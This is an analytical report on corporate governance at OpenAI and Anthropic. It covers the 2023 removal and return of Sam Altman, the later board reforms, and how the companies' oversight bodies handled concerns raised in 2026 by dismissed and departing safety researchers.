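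The summary does not clear Altman of lying, though it is easy to read that way. WilmerHale concluded that the old board's public statement accurately described why the directors dismissed him, which was that they thought he was not candid. The summary does not say whether they were right. The finding that his conduct "did not mandate removal" also leaves open whether it was bad enough to justify removal.

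WilmerHale also found that the decision did not arise from concerns about product safety or security. Toner's testimony seems to contradict this, since she said the GPT-4 Turbo release added to her worries. The two accounts are consistent if the directors objected less to the model than to what Altman had told them about its review. David Schizer, a former dean of Columbia Law School whom Musk's lawyers paid to testify, argued that a board cannot accept a false claim that a model needs no safety review, even if the model turns out to be safe. He assumed that Musk's lawyers could prove the facts, but the principle seems right, because a board that waits for a dangerous model before it objects to false information will often object too late.

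The main criticism of the review is that OpenAI never released the full report, as OODA Loop's *Sam Altman rejoins OpenAI board of directors* (2024) noted. Outsiders cannot tell whether WilmerHale asked Kwon about the safety review, which of the memo's claims it confirmed, or how it weighed them. Confidentiality has some justification, because witnesses may speak more freely and a published report can help people who want to sue. But OpenAI could have published the findings on each allegation without naming the witnesses. Techlife News' *OpenAI has full confidence in CEO Sam Altman after investigation* (2024) reported that Toner and McCauley responded in a joint statement that "deception, manipulation, and resistance to thorough oversight should be unacceptable", and said they had told the investigators the same.

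The review was also weaker because it took place after Altman had returned. Many of the witnesses worked for him again, and nearly all the staff had signed a letter demanding his return. A finding that he should go would have reopened a crisis in which the company had nearly lost most of its staff. Sutskever said he knew of no reason to doubt the independence of Taylor or Summers, and there is no sign that they acted in bad faith, but an inquiry held while Altman was on leave would have been easier to trust.

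### Why the dismissal failed

The reversal happened partly because so much of the board's evidence came from Murati. When she backed Altman, the directors lost the one executive who could have told staff, from her own experience, that the complaints were serious. Weak evidence alone does not explain the reversal, because most employees never saw the memo and so could not have rejected it for relying on secondhand claims.

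Poor process did more damage. Sutskever thought the board had rushed because its members were inexperienced as directors. In even a few weeks of inquiry, they could have confirmed examples and obtained a reply from Altman, and they would have had time to find an interim leader who supported them. But Altman would also have had time to find out and organize his supporters, which is what Sutskever feared. The directors could perhaps have interviewed a few key witnesses in secret, then put Altman on leave while outside lawyers finished the inquiry, so that staff would have had to accept a pause before a dismissal.

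The directors' silence then made things worse. Investors and employees had little information to weigh against Altman's account, and the staff letter attacked the board's process, which people did know about. But a fuller explanation probably would not have been enough. Many employees liked Altman, had a lot of money at stake, and might have thought a pattern of misleading statements justified a warning, not removal.

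OpenAI's dependence on its staff and on Microsoft best explains why the directors could not hold out. Microsoft provided money and custom-built supercomputers, had a licence to OpenAI's technology, and could offer jobs to the whole workforce. If they had left, the nonprofit board would have kept legal control of a company with hardly any employees. The board's process and communication probably explain why so many staff turned against it so quickly.

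This is a single case, so it can't show how often such dismissals fail. Other companies' boards dismiss chief executives without a staff revolt, and few of them face an offer from another company to hire all their employees.

### What OpenAI has changed since

OpenAI announced several reforms with the WilmerHale summary, and more followed, including the safety committee. These reforms address some of the problems of 2023 much better than others.

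| Problem in 2023 | Later change | What remains |
|---|---|---|
| Complaints reached directors through private talks and disappearing emails | An anonymous hotline for staff and contractors | Compliance receives the reports, and directors may not |
| Directors learned of launches and missed safety reviews late | A safety committee that can halt releases, with a chair entitled to the commercial board's papers | Management still prepares most of the information |
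| Directors had little experience of running boards | New directors such as Nicole Seligman, with experience at large companies | Experience does not guarantee an inquiry before a vote |
| Altman had no chance to respond, and nobody investigated fully | New governance guidelines and more board committees | The announced reforms include no procedure for accusations against the chief executive |
| The board had no convincing explanation or dependable interim leader | None announced | Directors would need to prepare both in secret |
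| Staff could leave together for Microsoft | None | A competitor or investor could make a similar offer |

No governance reform can remove the last problem, because staff are free to resign. Employees and investors also have far more to lose from a crisis now, because OpenAI's valuation had reached $852 billion by the time of the trial, about ten times its valuation in the 2023 share sale. Anthropic's directors would face a similar difficulty if they dismissed Dario Amodei.

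Investors also had some say in who joined OpenAI's board afterward. Microsoft suggested 14 possible directors after the crisis, but according to Lopatto, OpenAI appointed only one of them, Sue Desmond-Hellmann, and only later. Her vote could now decide whether Altman stays. Her career at the Gates Foundation suggests that she takes a charity's mission seriously, and Microsoft's suggestion does not make her Altman's ally. But directors who want to act on a report about him would have to convince her with better evidence than their predecessors had gathered in 2023.

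## What happened to concerns raised in 2026

In 2023 the complaints about Sam Altman came from two senior executives, one of them a director. The people who raised concerns publicly in 2026 had much less power. The clearest approach to OpenAI's safety committee was a letter from three safety researchers whom the company had dismissed. OpenAI defended the dismissals, but no public reply from the committee is known. A month earlier, a researcher had resigned from Anthropic and posted his warning on X. It is unclear whether he had first approached the company's directors or trustees.

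None of these four people is known to have accused a chief executive of secret wrongdoing, so their cases are only indirect evidence of how either body would handle such an accusation. The table also includes an older case because it involved someone who took a written concern to OpenAI's directors while working at the company.

| Who raised it | Concern | Known recipients | Known response | Still unknown |
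|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni, OpenAI, October 2026 | Their abrupt dismissals were making safety staff afraid to speak | The safety committee, Safety Advisory Group and Mission Advisory Council | OpenAI defended the dismissals | Whether the committee looked into them |
| Jacob Coxon, Anthropic, September 2026 | Anthropic and OpenAI cared more about winning a race than about safety | The public | Support from some Anthropic staff; an invitation to testify in New York | Whether he went to the board or the trust first |
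| Leopold Aschenbrenner, OpenAI, before the committee existed | Poor cybersecurity | OpenAI's board | By his account, a reprimand and later dismissal | What the directors did with his memo |

### Why OpenAI dismissed three researchers

The Wall Street Journal first reported the dismissals on 1 October 2026. Korbak and Balesni had both worked on OpenAI's investigation of the July break-in at Hugging Face. Korbak was also the technical contact for METR, which OpenAI had asked to examine the incident independently. Wang helped lead work on safety cases, which are structured arguments that a system is safe enough to use.

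OpenAI first said the three had violated its rules for handling sensitive information, according to CBS News' *OpenAI parts ways with 3 researchers it says mishandled sensitive information* (2026). It later added little detail, saying it had found a pattern of misconduct by the three, with a number of policy violations, according to Forlini's *Controversy swirls at OpenAI over 'abrupt' firing of safety team members* (2026). OpenAI did not connect the dismissals to METR or to the Hugging Face incident.

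Korbak said OpenAI called him into a meeting with its head of safety and told him it no longer trusted him, and that a security guard then took his badge and walked him out. He said the company told him aloud, but not in writing, that the reason was the way he had communicated with METR. "Talking to METR was my job," he wrote. In their letter, Korbak and colleagues said that the investigation was unprecedented, that OpenAI was developing its internal policies while the work was under way, and that he had made every effort to follow the policies in place at the time.

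Wang said OpenAI accused her of getting into an executive's email. By her account, the company had given her access for recruiting, and she asked IT to remove it when she no longer needed it. IT did not, and the executive's messages kept arriving in her inbox, where they looked the same as her own. When she opened a sensitive one by accident, she said, she told the executive within minutes and asked IT again to remove her access.

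Balesni had been working with other AI companies on commitments to keep models monitorable, so that people can check what a model is doing, largely by reading the reasoning it writes out before it acts. Korbak and colleagues wrote that he coordinated this work with board members and top executives, kept his managers informed, and removed sensitive details from documents before sharing them. They did not name the board members, but if any of them sit on the safety committee, the committee may already have known whether Balesni had permission.

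The three also denied being the source of an article in The Information on 1 September about the technique behind OpenAI's Astra model. They said the article had undermined their efforts to get companies to agree on limits.

They mentioned one other rumour, about "a shared board-level memo". They wrote that OpenAI had never raised it with them and that they believed it rested on a mistaken assumption. Outsiders cannot tell whether the rumour was that they had sent a memo to the directors or that they had leaked one meant for the directors. An employee who sends directors a memo may be reporting a concern in the way a board should want, but a company can reasonably dismiss someone for leaking board papers.

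### OpenAI's reply

The researchers published their letter on 8 October, and OpenAI answered on X the next morning. It said it had parted ways with them "after a thorough investigation found they violated clear policies on handling sensitive information", which it called a breach of trust, according to CBS News' *OpenAI defends firing AI safety researchers over alleged "breach of trust"* (2026). It also said the dismissals "were not about safety concerns or speaking out" and that it could not do its work without a high degree of trust, according to ABC News' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026).

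OpenAI had legitimate reasons to be brief. Employers rarely publish the details of a dismissal, partly to protect the former employee's privacy and partly because the employee might sue. If the case involved sensitive information, a full explanation could also spread that information further.

Some evidence also supports OpenAI's denial. Korbak and colleagues noted that 394 OpenAI employees had signed a petition called Pacing the Frontier, which popularized a term that Wang had coined. If the company had simply wanted to punish people for speaking out, it could have dismissed hundreds of others. But probably few of them had worked as closely with outside safety organizations as Korbak and Balesni had. Balesni wrote on X that OpenAI had dismissed the three for putting safety ahead of its near-term corporate interests. Wang warned the remaining staff that anyone who raised concerns or worked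 closely with outside groups "could be next, without being told why".

The researchers and OpenAI seem to agree on many of the facts. The researchers accept that Korbak was in close contact with METR, that Balesni shared edited documents outside the company, and that Wang opened an executive's email. The two sides disagree about whether this was allowed. OpenAI calls its policies clear, while the researchers describe policies still taking shape and norms that seemed to shift without warning. Both sides could be sincere if managers applied the rules loosely during the emergency in July and began to enforce them strictly after the leak in September.

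OpenAI's internal records would settle much of this. They should show when Wang asked IT to remove her access, what Balesni told his managers, and what the policy on outside evaluators was each time Korbak messaged METR. As directors of OpenAI Group, Adam D'Angelo, Paul Nakasone and Nicole Seligman could demand these records. It is unclear who carried out OpenAI's investigation, or whether any director reviewed its findings before the dismissals.

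### What the researchers asked for

Korbak and colleagues told the three bodies that they were writing because "you hold oversight responsibility for safety at OpenAI" and that the dismissals were directly relevant to it. They made three recommendations.

The dismissed researchers wanted OpenAI to keep its promise to place outside safety auditors inside the company. Altman had said on 12 September that independent evaluators would get ongoing access like that of employees. The researchers feared that OpenAI would use their dismissals as a reason to end its work with METR or give auditors much less access.

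They also asked OpenAI to preserve people's ability to monitor its most advanced models. In their view, nobody yet knows how to develop an unmonitorable model safely, and models are already becoming harder to monitor. They argued that OpenAI and its competitors should not do anything that makes models even harder to monitor while the companies depend on monitoring for safety.

The last recommendation was to protect open discussion between OpenAI's safety researchers and outside experts. The researchers wanted OpenAI to reaffirm publicly that staff could raise concerns inside and outside the company, and to set out clearly how staff may work with outside safety organizations. They also asked OpenAI to share their letter widely among staff.

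They did not ask for their jobs back, for a new inquiry into the dismissals, or for action against any executive. That made the letter easier for the safety committee to act on, because the committee has authority over safety procedures but not personnel. It could, for example, ask the company to write clear rules for contact with evaluators without deciding whether Korbak had broken the old ones.

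### What the safety committee is known to have done

Neither the committee nor its chair, Zico Kolter, is known to have replied publicly. It is unclear whether Paul Christiano, who joined the committee a month before the letter, has responded. The public answers came from OpenAI, whose treatment of staff was the subject of the complaint.

The committee had its own reason to ask about the dismissals. It was overseeing the Hugging Face investigation that Korbak and Balesni had worked on, and their dismissals might have made other staff less willing to tell METR or the committee what they knew. The committee could have asked for OpenAI's findings against the three or spoken privately to their former colleagues, but there is no public evidence of whether it did either.

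This is a poor test of how the committee would treat a secret accusation against Altman. The researchers had already lost their jobs, so the committee could no longer protect them from dismissal, and they had published their letter, so it had nothing to keep confidential. They also complained mainly about unclear rules and a climate of fear. Management can at least try to answer such complaints, but it could not credibly answer a charge that Altman had hidden a test result from the directors. So a committee willing to leave October's letter to the company might still take up such a charge itself. Likewise, a warm public reply to the researchers would have shown little about whether the committee would confront Altman.

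The dismissals may matter more for what staff learn from them. Proving an accusation against a leader usually requires sharing sensitive documents, and OpenAI dismissed these three for mishandling sensitive information. Even if the dismissals were justified, an employee with damaging evidence will want to know whether giving a document to a committee member counts as mishandling. The clear rules the researchers requested would help only if they covered sharing information with directors as well as with outside evaluators.

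### The outside assessors who arrived in November

OpenAI acted on part of the letter's first request on 16 November, when it announced its programme of embedded assessors. METR was one of the four organizations chosen, so the dismissals did not end its relationship with OpenAI. It is much less clear that the assessors have the access Altman promised.

NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) quotes critics who thought the programme fell far short. Sydney Von Arx, founder of the research group Nightingale, said that only two of the organizations seemed able to talk to employees and that none could read OpenAI's internal Slack messages. One assessor, Apollo Research, said that OpenAI approves a list of employees in advance. If anyone else makes contact, Apollo has to bring OpenAI into the conversation before discussing anything of substance.

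Because of that rule, most staff cannot report to Apollo confidentially. An evaluator who was not on the list and wanted to report Altman would have to let the company know before explaining the problem to Apollo. OpenAI told NPR that assessors could ask to speak to other employees, that no standards yet existed for such programmes, and that it expected the relationships to deepen over time. These are fair points about a pilot programme that mainly assesses models, but they do not help an employee who needs to keep the conversation secret.

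No public evidence connects the programme to the letter or the safety committee. Altman had promised it before the dismissals, and OpenAI might well have announced the same programme in November even if the researchers had never written the letter.

### The researcher who resigned from Anthropic

Jacob Coxon announced his resignation from Anthropic on 8 September 2026. He had spent three years at OpenAI and Anthropic working on pre-training, the first and largest stage of building a language model. He wrote that the two companies "are racing straight to self-improving superintelligence and gambling with our lives" (Huamani, 2026, *Anthropic researcher resigns with warning about the dangers of AI development*). He accused both of caring more about beating each other and foreign competitors than about safety.

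Coxon's posts reached more than 100 million people overnight. Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, replied publicly that Coxon was right and that the company did not yet have a plan (Stanciuc, 2026, *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives*). Other researchers had left AI companies with similar warnings, but Nolan thought this case was different because important staff still at Anthropic endorsed the warning (Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic researcher resigns, warning that AI companies are 'gambling with our lives'*).

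Senator Bernie Sanders agreed with Coxon and said he would introduce a bill to pause AI development. Within days, three senators who had disagreed about AI were supporting the same legislation, according to The News International's *Anthropic insider’s viral resignation reaches congress* (2026).

Coxon is also the Anthropic whistleblower in news coverage from a month later. The Straits Times' *Ex-Anthropic researcher Jacob Coxon to appear at New York City hearing* (2026) reported that he would testify to the New York City Council on 5 October, alongside representatives of large AI companies. The council's speaker, Julie Menin, had urged AI whistleblowers to come forward while the council considered a package of AI bills. Coxon seems to have testified as planned, since CBS News had a video that week about an Anthropic whistleblower who "doubles down" on an AI warning in testimony.

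The allegations that news outlets reported from Coxon's posts were about the companies' strategy, which anyone could observe and argue about, rather than the hidden wrongdoing that the word "whistleblower" usually implies. He is not known to have accused Dario Amodei of deceiving the directors or breaking a particular rule.

Anthropic's procedure for reporting noncompliance would have been a poor fit for his concern, because a researcher who thinks the whole AI race is reckless may have no breach of the scaling policy to report. The concern fits the trust's long-term purpose much better. The trustees could have listened to him and then asked the directors they elect whether competition was making safety a lower priority.

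Coxon may have written to a trustee or a director before he resigned. Public accounts of his resignation do not establish whether he did, or what reply, if any, he received, so there is no basis for saying that the trust ignored him. The trustees almost certainly saw his posts afterwards, but it is not known whether they discussed them with the company.

Going public got Coxon the attention of senators within days, which a private letter to a trustee would not have done. But it works better for a warning about an industry than for an accusation against one person. An employee who posted on X that the chief executive had hidden a test result would alert the executive before anyone had secured the evidence. Senators and city councillors also cannot suspend a leader's access to a model.

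### An earlier memo to OpenAI's board

The closest public example of an employee taking a safety concern straight to OpenAI's directors predates the safety committee. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a safety researcher, wrote a memo about what he saw as the company's terrible cybersecurity. *OpenAI #8*, Mowshowitz's June 2024 post on the blog thezvi, summarizes Aschenbrenner's account. He said that OpenAI did not respond to the memo at first, and that the company admonished him for sharing it with the board after a major security incident. OpenAI later dismissed him for leaking information that he said was already public.

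Mowshowitz warned that this was only one side of the story, and OpenAI had not responded when he wrote. Aschenbrenner could also have been dismissed for other reasons. In November 2023, for example, he refused to sign the staff letter demanding that the board resign, although nearly all his colleagues signed it.

If his account is accurate, directors received a written warning from a current employee and did not stop the company from reprimanding him for it, though they may not have known about the reprimand. A recipient that wants to protect an employee who sends such a memo therefore has to tell management that the employee was entitled to send it, and check a few months later whether that person still works there.

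OpenAI cited the handling of information in both Aschenbrenner's case and that of Korbak, Wang and Balesni. The company may use such charges against critics, or people worried about safety may be more inclined to share information widely and so break the rules more often. Two disputed cases are too few to decide between these explanations, especially as the public has seen little of OpenAI's evidence in either.

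### How much to read into public silence

OpenAI's committee may have handled the October letter well without saying anything publicly. Kolter has said that the committee's proceedings are confidential, and an inquiry into how the company treated three people would involve personnel records and legal advice. Members may also have stayed quiet because they expected a lawsuit. The public would have heard nothing whether they read the findings and agreed with OpenAI, privately told management to write clearer rules, or did nothing.

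Public silence is even weaker evidence about accusations against a chief executive, because a careful recipient would hide the inquiry from the accused as well as the public. OpenAI's independent directors kept their discussions about Altman secret in 2023, and most details of Ilya Sutskever's memo emerged only through a lawsuit years later. An employee could have sent a similar memo about Altman to the safety committee this autumn, or one about Dario Amodei to Anthropic's trustees, without the public learning of it.

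The cases that become public are also likely to be those that went badly. If a director quietly resolves a complaint and the employee keeps their job, neither has much reason to post about it on X. People who have resigned or lost their jobs have more reason to speak and less to lose. Five such cases over about three years therefore cannot show how often these companies mistreat staff who raise concerns.

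But staff have to judge these bodies by what they can see. OpenAI's staff have seen the company dismiss three safety researchers, with no public sign that the safety committee asked why. Even if the committee did ask, some staff will reasonably conclude that writing to it is not worth the risk.

The committee and the trust could, without endangering an inquiry, publish each year how many reports they received from staff, how many of those concerned senior leaders, and how many led to an outside investigation. Very small numbers might identify someone, so the two bodies could combine several years or give ranges. Kolter has already told a court how many model delays the committee formally requested, and the committee could be equally open about how many employees have written to it.
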